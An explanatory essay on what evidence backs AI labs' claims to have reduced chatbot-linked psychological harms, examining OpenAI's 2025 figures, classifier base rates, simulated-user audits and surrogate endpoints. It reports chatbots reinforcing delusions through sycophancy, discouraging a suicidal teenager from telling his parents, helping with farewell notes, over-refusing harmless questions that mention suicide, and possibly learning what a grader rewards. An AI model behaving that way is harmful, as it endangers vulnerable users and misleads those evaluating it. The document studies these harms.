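# What evidence should back a lab's claim that psychological harms from a chatbot are mitigated

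## What it means to say a psychological harm is mitigated

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to generate fluent text. People use them for work and study, and to talk about loneliness, illness and suicidal thoughts. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) collected surveys in which between 24% and 48.7% of users turned to such models for their mental health. Families, clinicians and journalists have linked some of these conversations to suicides, delusions and unhealthy attachment. AI labs have responded by changing their products and announcing that the changes work. A lab makes a mitigation claim when it states publicly that it has reduced a psychological harm linked to its chatbot.

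On October 14, 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote that the company had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could therefore safely relax most of its restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). Thirteen days later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 65% to 80% fewer replies fell short of the company's own written standard. Whether fewer substandard replies amount to mitigated mental health issues depends on what "mitigate" means, and the wording matters legally. In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT hurt children and that the company deceived adults, as Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. OpenAI replied that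 it had already built protections for children into the product and would continue to do so.

### The harms at issue

Suicide and self-harm are the gravest psychological harms. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-year-old who died in 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot that discussed suicide at length and never encouraged him to speak to his family or a professional. A 16-year-old died in 2025 after a chatbot discouraged him from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts. A chatbot might contribute by missing the danger, approving of a wish to die, supplying harmful information, or steering a person away from those who could help. In the studies that Zuromski and colleagues reviewed, chatbots responded best to explicit statements and less well when a person hinted or the danger emerged over many messages. They also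 refused harmless questions because the word "suicide" appeared in them. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* lists at least three suicides or attempts in which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had played a part, but it draws on press accounts, not clinical records.

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions, which are false beliefs that a person keeps despite contrary evidence. Mania is a state of abnormally high mood and energy, sometimes with delusions. Chatbots are suspected of contributing to both through sycophancy, their tendency to agree with the user. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerability and pattern of use interact with sycophancy and with hallucination, in which a chatbot presents false statements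 as fact. A user voices a suspicion, the chatbot affirms and elaborates it, and the user returns more convinced. *The Parallel Consultation* calls this loop an "amplification spiral", but warns that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the existing reports cannot establish cause.

Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being. Participants in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) increasingly turned to AI companions (chatbots that play a friend or partner) for reassurance and help with personal troubles, and some became distressed when the companion's behaviour changed. Measures of dependence are weak. Diel and colleagues found that researchers mostly adapt questionnaires about smartphone or social media addiction, or write their own, and that nobody had checked the results against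 clinical assessments. A claim that dependence has fallen is therefore less clear than a claim that suicide attempts have fallen.

Loneliness can be both a reason for using a chatbot and a result of using one. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites experiments in which an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness, particularly when users felt heard, and other work in which lonely users grew more distant from people as they kept using one. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through reduced human contact. Flattery may add to this isolation. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* cites research in which sycophantic replies made users more confident in their own beliefs and less willing to repair conflicts with other people. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, compulsive use, poor sleep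 and withdrawal can all develop even when the chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe. A lab that grades replies one at a time might therefore miss these harms.

### How often the harms occur

The review by Diel and colleagues, which *npj Digital Medicine* published on August 20, 2026, is a scoping review: a map of what researchers have written on a subject, without an attempt to pool their results. The team searched five databases in September 2025, made a supplementary search that November, and kept 119 of 3,137 articles. From the 32 that were conceptual (essays, editorials, narrative reviews) they compiled 22 types of harm and risk, in five overlapping groups:

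- direct psychiatric and psychological harm, including suicidality, psychosis and dependence
- harm to behaviour and relationships
- harm to thinking and learning
- failures in what the chatbot writes, such as hallucination, bias and sycophancy
- structural risks, such as poor privacy or the sudden shutdown of a service

The number 22 is thus a count of authors' concerns, and it mixes injuries with their possible causes. Sycophancy, for example, harms no one until a user acts on it or forms a belief because of it.

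Diel and colleagues report very little about frequency. It is unclear how often hallucination, bias or sycophancy occurs in mental health conversations, or how these problems affect users. The frequency and effects of the psychiatric and relational harms described in the conceptual papers are also unclear. Of 29 empirical articles about mental health support, 18 tested chatbots on written scenarios or benchmarks, and only two examined patients' interactions with a chatbot. Six of the seven articles on AI psychosis were conceptual. Diel and colleagues write that the causal link between bad replies and users' mental health "remains unresearched".

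The review looked only for harms, included preprints and did not assess the quality of the studies. Agreement between reviewers on which articles to include was moderate (0.44, where 1 is perfect), so another team might have chosen a somewhat different 119. The review also reports finding no randomized trials, although it describes one with 981 participants in its discussion of dependence.

For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 on 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They looked for AI-related words, then read the matching notes of patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. They found that chatbot use had worsened psychosis in 28 patients, or 0.013% of the total. It had amplified existing symptoms in 18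 of them and appeared to set off new ones in three. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode. The true number is probably higher, because the search could find only cases where a clinician had learned of the chatbot use and recorded it. In a similar search in Denmark, researchers identified 38 patients with potentially harmful consequences from chatbot use, including 11 with worsened delusions, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*.

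Bergson and colleagues see their 0.013% as converging with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the comparison is weak. OpenAI counted users with signs of illness, whatever the cause, while the Vanderbilt team counted patients whose notes described a chatbot making the illness worse. Panellists in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* concluded that chatbots are likely harming people and that nobody can measure how much. A lab that claims to have reduced harm therefore usually lacks a baseline for the comparison.

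### Four readings of the claim

A lab that says it has mitigated a psychological harm can mean at least four things. It can mean that the chatbot gives a smaller share of bad replies (the response reading), that fewer users receive a bad reply (the exposure reading), that fewer users come to harm (the outcome reading), or that the remaining harm is low enough to tolerate (the acceptability reading).

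A hypothetical example shows how these can differ. Each week, a lab's chatbot talks with 100,000 people in distress. Each person receives five relevant replies, and one reply in ten is bad. If bad replies occur at random, a user's chance of receiving at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the share of bad replies and n is the number of replies. Here that is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Each week 200 of these people come to serious harm, and an independent panel has decided that it would accept at most 50. The lab then releases an update that cuts the share of bad replies from 10% to 4%. The table shows three possible outcomes.

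| | Before the update | Conversations grow longer | Only harmless lapses disappear | Some harmful replies disappear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bad replies | 10% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Replies per person | 5 | 13 | 5 | 5 |
| People who receive a bad reply | 41,000 | 41,000 | 18,500 | 18,500 |
| People who come to harm | 200 | 200 | 200 | 120 |
| Panel's limit | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If people in distress like the improved chatbot and stay for 13 replies instead of five, just as many of them will see a bad reply as before. The harm is then mitigated on the response reading, because a smaller share of replies are bad, but not on the exposure reading. If conversations stay the same length but the update removes only lapses that nobody acted on, such as a missing helpline number, exposure falls by more than half but 200 people a week are still harmed. If the update also removes some of the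 replies that caused harm, 80 fewer people are harmed each week, so the harm is mitigated on the outcome reading too. The remaining 120 are still more than twice the number the panel would accept.

The response, exposure and outcome readings of "mitigated" all compare the chatbot before and after a change. The acceptability reading instead compares the remaining harm with a limit, which somebody has to choose and defend. A harm that was very rare from the start could meet that limit without any mitigation.

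Altman spoke of mental health issues and of relaxing restrictions safely, which most people would take as a claim about outcomes and acceptable risk, but the percentages OpenAI published afterwards measure the chatbot's responses.

### From fewer bad replies to less harm

A lab with evidence about replies can still argue that users are better off. The argument needs five premises:

1. The lab's written standard picks out the harmful responses.
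2. The lab measures accurately how often the chatbot breaks that standard.
3. Those responses cause harm to users.
4. No new harm offsets the gain.
5. The gain lasts.

Experts do not fully agree on what premise 1 requires. When clinicians judged replies for OpenAI as desirable or undesirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If they had each marked half the replies undesirable at random, they would have agreed about 50% of the time, so by that baseline their agreement was about halfway between chance and full agreement. Some common criteria are also doubtful. Many researchers count a referral to a crisis line as a sign of a good reply, but Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis. None of them reported using a crisis line, and some found the referral distressing. A higher compliance rate, the share of replies that meet the lab's own standard,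 means less harm to users only to the extent that the standard correctly identifies harmful replies.

Premise 2 is hard to satisfy because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is dangerous, and that an automatic detector catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 conversations, it will flag 90 dangerous and 999 harmless ones. More than nine in ten flags are false, so the rate of bad replies among flagged conversations mostly describes replies to people who were in no danger. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate false alarms to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. The detector also misses ten dangerous conversations, and the replies in these may be among the worst, because hints and gradual disclosures are difficult for both the detector and the chatbot to recognize. In a 2026 update, OpenAI called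 recognizing risk that becomes clear only over time a "difficult, long-term challenge".

Premise 3 limits how much harm better replies can prevent. Let *a* be the share of all cases of harm that substandard replies cause, and *r* the proportional cut in those replies. If harm is proportional to the number of such replies, cases fall by *a* × *r*. The hypothetical lab cut bad replies by 60%. Cases would fall by 40%, from 200 to 120, if bad replies had caused two thirds of them, but by only 6% if they had caused a tenth. The literature that Diel and colleagues reviewed contains no estimate of *a*. The reviewers note that users may also recognise a bad reply and ignore it.

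An update can cause new harm, which would make premise 4 false. Zuromski and colleagues cite a study in which only 4% of replies to suicide-related queries contained evidence-based prevention content, which they take as a possible sign of excessive caution. A change in a chatbot's manner can also be a loss for people who depend on it. Diel and colleagues describe interviews with 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down, who compared losing it to the death of a loved one. Premise 4 can also fail if conversations get longer, because more exposure can cancel out a lower rate of bad replies, or if a lab loosens safeguards and justifies this by its earlier success.

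The last premise can fail within a single conversation. In one study that Zuromski and colleagues reviewed, unsafe content increased as the exchange went on, and OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists safeguards in long conversations among those that need strengthening. The premise can also fail over months, as labs replace their models. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones, so outsiders may struggle to notice.

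### How studies separate cause from coincidence

Supporting the causal premise requires studies of people. The main obstacle is confounding, in which another factor influences both chatbot use and the outcome, so the two are correlated even if neither affects the other. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose delusions a chatbot appeared to reinforce during a manic episode. Drugs had induced the episode, and mania could have made him both more deluded and more inclined to keep using the chatbot. Psychological problems can also lead to chatbot use. In a study of 3,843 adolescents cited by Diel and colleagues, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression.

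A randomized trial deals with both problems by assigning people to groups at random, so that the groups differ at the outset only by chance. The control group does not receive the thing being tested, so its results show what would have happened anyway. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Chatting had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships relative to the games. This counts against the simple view that companions isolate people, though three weeks is a short time for friendships to weaken.

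Blinding means keeping participants, or the people who assess them, from knowing which treatment each participant received. It matters because expectations affect how people report their moods. Participants can tell a chatbot from a word game, but a lab comparing two versions of the same chatbot could often keep users from knowing which one they had.

A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate that allows for chance, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. For the 28 Vanderbilt patients, a standard calculation gives an interval of roughly 0.009% to 0.019%. This interval doesn't account for patients whose clinicians never asked about chatbots.

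## Tests of what the chatbot says

OpenAI measured every improvement it reported in October 2025 with response-level tests, which assess what the chatbot says rather than what happens to the user. Labs and outside researchers run four main kinds of these tests, which differ in where the user's messages come from and who grades the replies.

| Test | Who writes the user's messages | Who grades the replies |
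|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | The lab, in advance | A language model |
| Clinicians' ratings | The lab, in advance | Psychiatrists, psychologists or other clinicians |
| Simulated users | A language model that plays a person in distress | A language model |
| Production traffic | Real users of the deployed product | Usually a language model, after a classifier has picked out the relevant messages |

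OpenAI based its claim on hard prompts, clinicians' ratings and production traffic. Outsiders rarely see production traffic, and two independent evaluations from 2026 relied on simulated users.

### Hard prompts

A lab first writes a guide to what good and bad replies look like, which OpenAI calls a taxonomy. The lab then collects difficult conversations and has the chatbot write the next reply in each. A second language model, the grader, marks each reply as a pass or a fail. The compliance rate is the share of replies that pass.

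OpenAI's test for psychosis, mania and related symptoms contains more than 1,000 conversations. The version of GPT-5 that the company released on August 15, 2025 passed 27% of them, and the version of October 3 passed 92%. Failures therefore fell from 73% to 8%, a cut of 89%. (The rise of 65 percentage points is unrelated to the 65% cut that OpenAI reported for real conversations. The two numbers match by coincidence.)

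It is not obvious what a pass means. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to its report on the model's safety tests, the main measure is whether a reply avoids content that company policy forbids. In its public post, OpenAI described what appear to be the same scores as measures of compliance with "desired behaviors", which is a higher standard. For example, if a user says that strangers are following him and the chatbot changes the subject, the reply might contain nothing forbidden, but few psychiatrists would consider it good.

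The choice of conversations can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Suppose an old chatbot fails in 1,000 of 100,000 ordinary conversations, and a new one fails in 80 of those 1,000 and in 620 others. The failure rate drops by 92% on a test made up of the old failures, but by only 30% across all 100,000 conversations, from 1,000 failures to 700. OpenAI's test was less extreme, since the August model passed some of it, but it was still better suited to finding old mistakes than new ones.

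Failures fell by 47% and 44% on two of OpenAI's self-harm tests that existed before the update, compared with 90% and 95% on its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance (all four figures are calculated from the addendum's unrounded scores). Selection could explain part of the gap, and so could OpenAI's longer history of work on self-harm, which left less to fix.

High scores on a fixed set of prompts also reveal little about other conversations once a lab has trained a model on that set. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* invokes Goodhart's law on this point, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people optimize for it. OpenAI did not report training on its test conversations, but it used the same taxonomies to teach the model and to track its performance. A model trained that way could learn what the grader rewards without becoming equally good at whatever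 the taxonomies leave out. An outside group could check for this with its own prompts and its own standard.

### Clinicians' ratings

An automated grader repeats any mistakes in the lab's policy, whereas clinicians can use their own judgement. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies for OpenAI from the new GPT-5 and earlier models. In conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, they found 39% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from the older GPT-4o (n=677). The sample sizes for the three harms add up to 1,814, so they evidently count replies.

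OpenAI reported a 39% relative fall in undesired replies without the underlying rates or a confidence interval. The rate could have fallen from 40% to about 24%, or from 10% to about 6%. If half of the 677 replies came from each model and the ratings were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from a 23% fall to a 51% fall in the first case, and from a 64% fall to a 3% rise in the second, where chance alone could explain the result. The first case is more likely because OpenAI picked hard conversations, but labs should report the rates so that readers don't have to guess.

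OpenAI's clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, which further complicates the result. If their disagreements are random slips, they make a real improvement look smaller. Suppose each clinician misjudges 15% of replies. Two clinicians would then agree about 75% of the time, as OpenAI's did. If undesired replies truly fell from 40% to 10%, a cut of 75%, the clinicians' ratings would show a fall from 43% to 22%, a cut of only 49%. In that case, the 39% might understate what the update achieved.

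Evidence suggests that raters' disagreements are not random. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) describes an experiment in which three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented messages. They often disagreed, most of all when the user was suicidal or at risk of self-harm. Through interviews, the researchers traced the disagreements to the psychiatrists' training and clinical frameworks, some of which put safety first while others prioritize keeping the person engaged or cultural context. When the team polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, the answers split almost evenly. Kiana Jafari, the study's first author, argues that averaging such ratings steers a model towards "no one's ideal at all".

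If Jafari is right, a single figure such as 39% combines several standards, and the improvement could be large by one and negligible by another. A lab could report the result separately for each framework. It could also say whether the raters knew which model had written each reply, which OpenAI did not say. Blinding matters here because the network of clinicians that rated the replies had also helped write ideal replies for OpenAI.

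### Production traffic

To see how the chatbot behaves with ordinary users, which hard prompts and clinicians' ratings don't show, a lab can examine production traffic, meaning real conversations with the deployed product. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, flags messages that seem relevant. The lab then grades the replies and compares the share of bad ones before and after an update. OpenAI estimated that its update cut substandard replies by 65% in challenging conversations related to mental health, such as those with signs of psychosis or mania.

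These conversations are a tiny part of the traffic. OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear among 0.07% of weekly users and in 0.01% of messages. It found explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent among 0.15% of weekly users, and signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages. Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment appeared among 0.15% of weekly users and in 0.03% of messages. The three groups overlap. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) mentions more than one billion weekly users, and 0.07% of that total would be at least 700,000 people a week.

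At 0.01%, or 1 message in 10,000, relevant messages are ten times rarer than the dangerous conversations in the earlier example, so even a much better classifier raises mostly false flags. Take one with 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of the relevant messages, and 99.9% specificity, meaning that it correctly ignores 99.9% of the others. Among a million messages, 100 are relevant, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the remaining 999,900, which is about 1,000 messages. Only 90 of the 1,090 flags are right, or about 8%. In general, the share of correct flags is

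*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share of messages that are relevant, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity. For nine flags in ten to be right, the specificity in this example would have to be 99.999%. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, but it published neither the sensitivity nor the specificity of its own system.

False flags distort estimates of how common the problem is. In the example, the classifier flags 0.109% of messages, about 11 times the true share. A lab can subtract the false flags it expects, but the result is accurate only if the lab knows the specificity almost exactly. If it believes the specificity is 99.9% but it is 99.89%, the corrected estimate is about twice the true value. Counting users is even harder. Someone who sends 50 harmless messages in a week has a 4.9% chance of at least one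 false flag (1 − 0.999⁵⁰), which is 70 times the 0.07% of users OpenAI is trying to count. A usable classifier therefore has to be far more specific than this one or require several signs before it counts a user.

False flags can also make the overall figure improve when replies to people in danger have not. Suppose the chatbot replies badly to 10% of flagged messages, whether relevant or not. That makes 9 bad replies to the 90 relevant messages and 100 to the 1,000 others. If an update cuts the 100 to 29 and leaves the 9 unchanged, bad replies to flagged messages fall by 65%, from 109 to 38. Nothing suggests that this happened at OpenAI, but the published figure doesn't rule it out.

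The usual remedy is a second check. Suppose a clinician or a slower, more accurate model rereads the 1,090 flagged messages, and this check also has 90% sensitivity but 99% specificity. That leaves 81 relevant and 10 irrelevant messages, so 89% of the remaining flags are correct. However, the two steps together miss 19 of the 100 relevant messages. To find out what those 19 contain, the lab would have to read a random sample of unflagged traffic, which would take an enormous number of messages to turn up a few.

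Another weakness of comparing traffic before and after an update is that other things change too. Around the time of the update, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks and sent some sensitive conversations to safer models. It credits its 65% cut for suicide and self-harm to the new model and additional safeguards together. The update can also change what people write. If the new chatbot stops reinforcing a user's delusion, the user might write fewer delusional messages, and the conversations that remain in the sample could be easier or harder for the chatbot to handle than before.

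### Why OpenAI's figures differ

The table shows the reduction in bad replies that each method found. The automated figures are calculated from OpenAI's rounded compliance rates.

| Harm | Production traffic, compared with the August GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o | Automated test, compared with the August GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 65% | 39% (n=677) | 89% (compliance from 27% to 92%) |
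| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (n=630) | 61% (from 77% to 91%) |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% (n=507) | 94% (from 50% to 97%) |

The three results for psychosis and mania range from 39% to 89%, but they measure different things. The automated test used conversations that OpenAI had selected because earlier models failed on them, which left a lot of room for improvement. Traffic contains easier conversations and probably false flags. The clinicians judged whether a reply was desirable, and clinicians can differ on that, while the automated grader applied a written policy that had also guided the training.

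OpenAI also used different baselines, comparing the new model with the August GPT-5 in user traffic and in the automated test, but with GPT-4o in the clinicians' ratings. Readers can't convert one figure into another without knowing how the August GPT-5 and GPT-4o compare. If clinicians had also rated the August model, readers could have separated the effect of the baseline from the effect of the grader.

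The "65% to 80%" in OpenAI's announcement matches the range of the traffic figures. Traffic is a reasonable choice for a headline because it involves real users, but its measurements are the hardest to check. The figures from the clinicians, the only human graders, range from 39% to 52% and are the lowest for all three harms. OpenAI's evidence supports the claim that the new model broke the company's standard less often, probably much less often, but it does not support a precise percentage.

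### Simulated users

Unlike a prepared prompt, a simulated user (a model or script that plays a person in distress) can react to what the chatbot says. If the chatbot agrees with a suspicion, for example, the simulated user can raise a bigger one.

*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of this kind called SIM-VAIL. *Nature Medicine* later published the study, but the figures here are from the February 2026 preprint. The team created 30 user profiles by combining five psychiatric vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment, meaning a fear of being abandoned) with six things a user might want, such as confirmation of a belief or permission to do something risky. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played each profile in three separate conversations with each of nine chatbots,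 for a total of 810 conversations of at most ten turns each (a turn is one message and its reply). Another model then scored every turn and every whole conversation from 1 to 10 on 39 dimensions. Three psychiatrists had chosen 13 of these dimensions beforehand as relevant to mental health.

The chatbots' behaviour was most concerning with simulated psychosis and mania. Newer chatbots did better than older ones, except for the Grok models. Scores tended to get worse as a conversation went on, most steeply in mania and psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe, some went wrong early and stayed bad, some recovered, and some deteriorated gradually, which a test of a single reply would miss.

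Weilnhammer and colleagues attribute the deterioration to a loop in which usually supportive behaviour feeds a particular symptom. For example, a user with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks whether something is contaminated, the chatbot reassures him, the relief fades and he asks again. The published version adds an experiment on the loop in which, according to the University of Oxford, replacing one concerning reply early in a conversation made the later exchanges safer. This is good evidence that a chatbot's early replies affect its later ones, at least with simulated users.

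Weilnhammer and colleagues also warn that reducing one risk may increase another. Their evidence is weak, because they inferred this from how scores varied together, not from changing a chatbot and retesting it. In that analysis, the risks mostly rose and fell together. One dimension, which ran from good therapeutic quality to generally concerning behaviour, accounted for 62% of the variation. The next, which separated harms such as dependence from harms such as stigma, accounted for less than 9%.

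Two different grader models gave consistent scores, with a correlation of 0.9, where 1 is perfect, but both could make the same mistakes. In the preprint, the psychiatrist who checked the scores was one of the researchers, although Oxford reports substantial agreement with clinicians in the published version. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played the users, also had the lowest score for concerning behaviour of the nine chatbots. It may be the safest, but the team would need to repeat the audit with another model playing the users to be sure. Oxford cautions that SIM-VAIL deliberately stresses chatbots, so its results do not indicate how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

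Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a much larger evaluation on August 31, 2026. It covered 77 model variants released by eight developers between May 2024 and July 2026. Transluce created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them difficult edge cases. It generated more than 50,000 conversations, or about four between each user and each variant if they were spread evenly. Automated judges looked for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with over 30 clinical experts. Half of these behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the rest are exploratory.

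GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations, while the newest models did so in 2% to 36%. Transluce found that the newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and that they connected users with human support more often. These results support OpenAI's account of the direction of change, using a different standard and different graders, and extend the finding to other labs.

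The remaining failures mostly appeared when a model treated the user's situation as a task. Recent models still helped with fiction about suicide when details suggested that the user was writing about themselves, and in a few cases they helped with farewell notes. Axios' *Study* (2026) adds that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly occur in the same reply, as when a chatbot urges the user to seek support and then supplies the requested text. Such a reply passes a test that looks for a referral but fails one that looks for harmful help, so a single compliance rate depends on which the lab counts. Results on referrals are also mixed. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes newer research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to direct users to help.

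Most outside testers reach a model through its API, which is meant for software developers, while most consumers use an app, where the lab may add instructions and safeguards. A lab could object that outsiders are testing the wrong product. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare the two. Transluce found that models were not generally safer in the apps, apart from banners that point to sources of help. This weakens the objection for current models. The older models are no longer available in the apps, so Transluce could test them only through the API, and its figure of 69% to 82% may not match what users experienced at the time.

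Transluce also had better information about real users than most outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned user chats, a week's worth according to *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026), and sent Transluce anonymized patterns instead of the conversations. Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users more realistic, but this meant that the labs under evaluation supplied part of the test material. Transluce signed legal agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and published a template of them. It also published a disclosure, under the AEF-1 standard, of how the working conditions might have affected its independence. Because it released the transcripts, user profiles and scoring rules as well, other researchers can regrade the conversations using different criteria, which they cannot do with OpenAI's traffic figures.

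### How far these tests support a claim

The best argument for response-level tests is that they are fast, repeatable and safe. A lab can run them before every release without exposing anyone in distress to a chatbot that might make things worse. Transluce points out that it can test every model with the same simulated user, whereas no two real conversations are the same. The tests also make rare situations easy to study. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a lab would have to search 500 million real messages to find 50,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. A bad result is especially useful because it gives the lab good reason to hold back a release before anyone is hurt, for example if the new model reinforces delusions more often than the old one.

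A good result supports a claim about the chatbot's replies. To support a claim about users, a lab also needs the five premises set out earlier, and the tests are more informative about some of these than others. Clinicians' ratings provide some support for the premise that the lab's standard identifies harmful replies, but they record what experts expect to be harmful, and the experts disagree. These methods can properly test the premise that the lab measures its replies accurately, provided that the lab publishes the error rates of its classifiers and graders.

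Simulated conversations cannot test the premise that bad replies cause harm, because a simulated user cannot be harmed. When the simulated user becomes more convinced of a delusion, a language model has only written text in which a person becomes more convinced. A real person might have ignored the reply or closed the app.

These tests provide little evidence about whether new harms offset the gain. They can detect a side effect in the replies if someone checks for it. In OpenAI's addendum, for example, the hallucination rate on a set of factual questions rose slightly, from 0.49 to 0.52, between the August and October models. But these tests cannot show whether users spend more time with the improved chatbot or leave it for a less careful competitor.

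A lab can partly test whether the gain lasts by rerunning the same tests on each new model and by making the conversations longer. OpenAI reported over 95% reliability on long conversations it had chosen for their difficulty. But SIM-VAIL's conversations stopped after ten turns and Transluce's averaged about 20 messages, while the 14-year-old who died in 2024 had been talking to a chatbot for months.

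## Which outcomes count as evidence of less harm

An endpoint is the outcome that a study is designed to measure. People care most about how they feel, how well they function and whether they survive, but these outcomes can take years and thousands of participants to measure. Many researchers therefore use a surrogate endpoint, a quicker or easier measure that stands in for the outcome that matters. For example, a trial of a treatment meant to prevent strokes can measure blood pressure within weeks. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite estimates that 20% to 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition. A lab also relies on a surrogate when it offers a compliance rate as evidence that its users are better off.

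### A surrogate that improved while patients died

After a heart attack, having more than ten extra heartbeats an hour is a strong predictor of sudden death, according to the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016). Certain drugs suppress these beats, and doctors came to prescribe them to hundreds of thousands of patients a year (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, 2020), although nobody had shown that the drugs helped patients live longer.

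The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats also prevent deaths. Researchers first tried three drugs on 2,309 patients. In 1,727 of them a drug suppressed the extra beats, and the researchers randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo. The surrogate had therefore improved in every patient before the comparison began, and the drugs would have looked successful if the researchers had measured only heartbeats. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%), according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The researchers stopped giving both drugs. In the final count, summarized in Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo had died, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

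### What validates a surrogate

According to DeMets and colleagues, a valid surrogate must correlate strongly with the outcome that matters, and a treatment's effect on the surrogate must fully capture the treatment's net effect on that outcome. Extra heartbeats met only the first requirement.

For the second requirement, the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group asks for a clear account of the mechanism and, in most cases, several randomized trials. Researchers then check whether the treatments with the largest effects on the surrogate also have the largest effects on the outcome.

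Cancer research shows why this check is necessary. Patients whose tumours shrink tend to live longer, but shrinkage is an imperfect surrogate for survival when judging a drug. DeMets and colleagues report that in 24 trials of checkpoint inhibitors, which help the immune system attack tumours, the correlation between a drug's effect on shrinkage and its effect on survival was only 0.57 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.89). Variation in the drugs' effects on shrinkage therefore accounted for about a third of the variation in their effects on survival (0.57² ≈ 0.32).

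### Whether a compliance rate qualifies

A compliance rate does not currently meet either requirement. Diel and colleagues found that the link between bad replies and users' mental health had not been researched, so even the correlation is unknown. A lab could check whether users who receive more bad replies fare worse. It would probably find that they do, but people in a worse state also send messages that are harder to answer well, so the bad replies could be a sign of trouble, as the extra heartbeats were, rather than its cause.

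DeMets and colleagues describe three ways surrogate outcomes in drug trials fail the second requirement. Each matches a problem raised earlier: the update removes only harmless lapses, the harm arises in a way the standard doesn't cover, or the update has side effects, such as making some users more attached to the chatbot.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that suggests this last worry is realistic. The researchers altered a language model so that they could adjust how strongly it behaved like a friend, then randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to different settings for four weeks. The friendly behaviour rose steadily with the setting, but users' attachment peaked at a moderate level. A lab that toned down an extremely friendly chatbot to that level would therefore have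 improved its response-level score while making users more attached.

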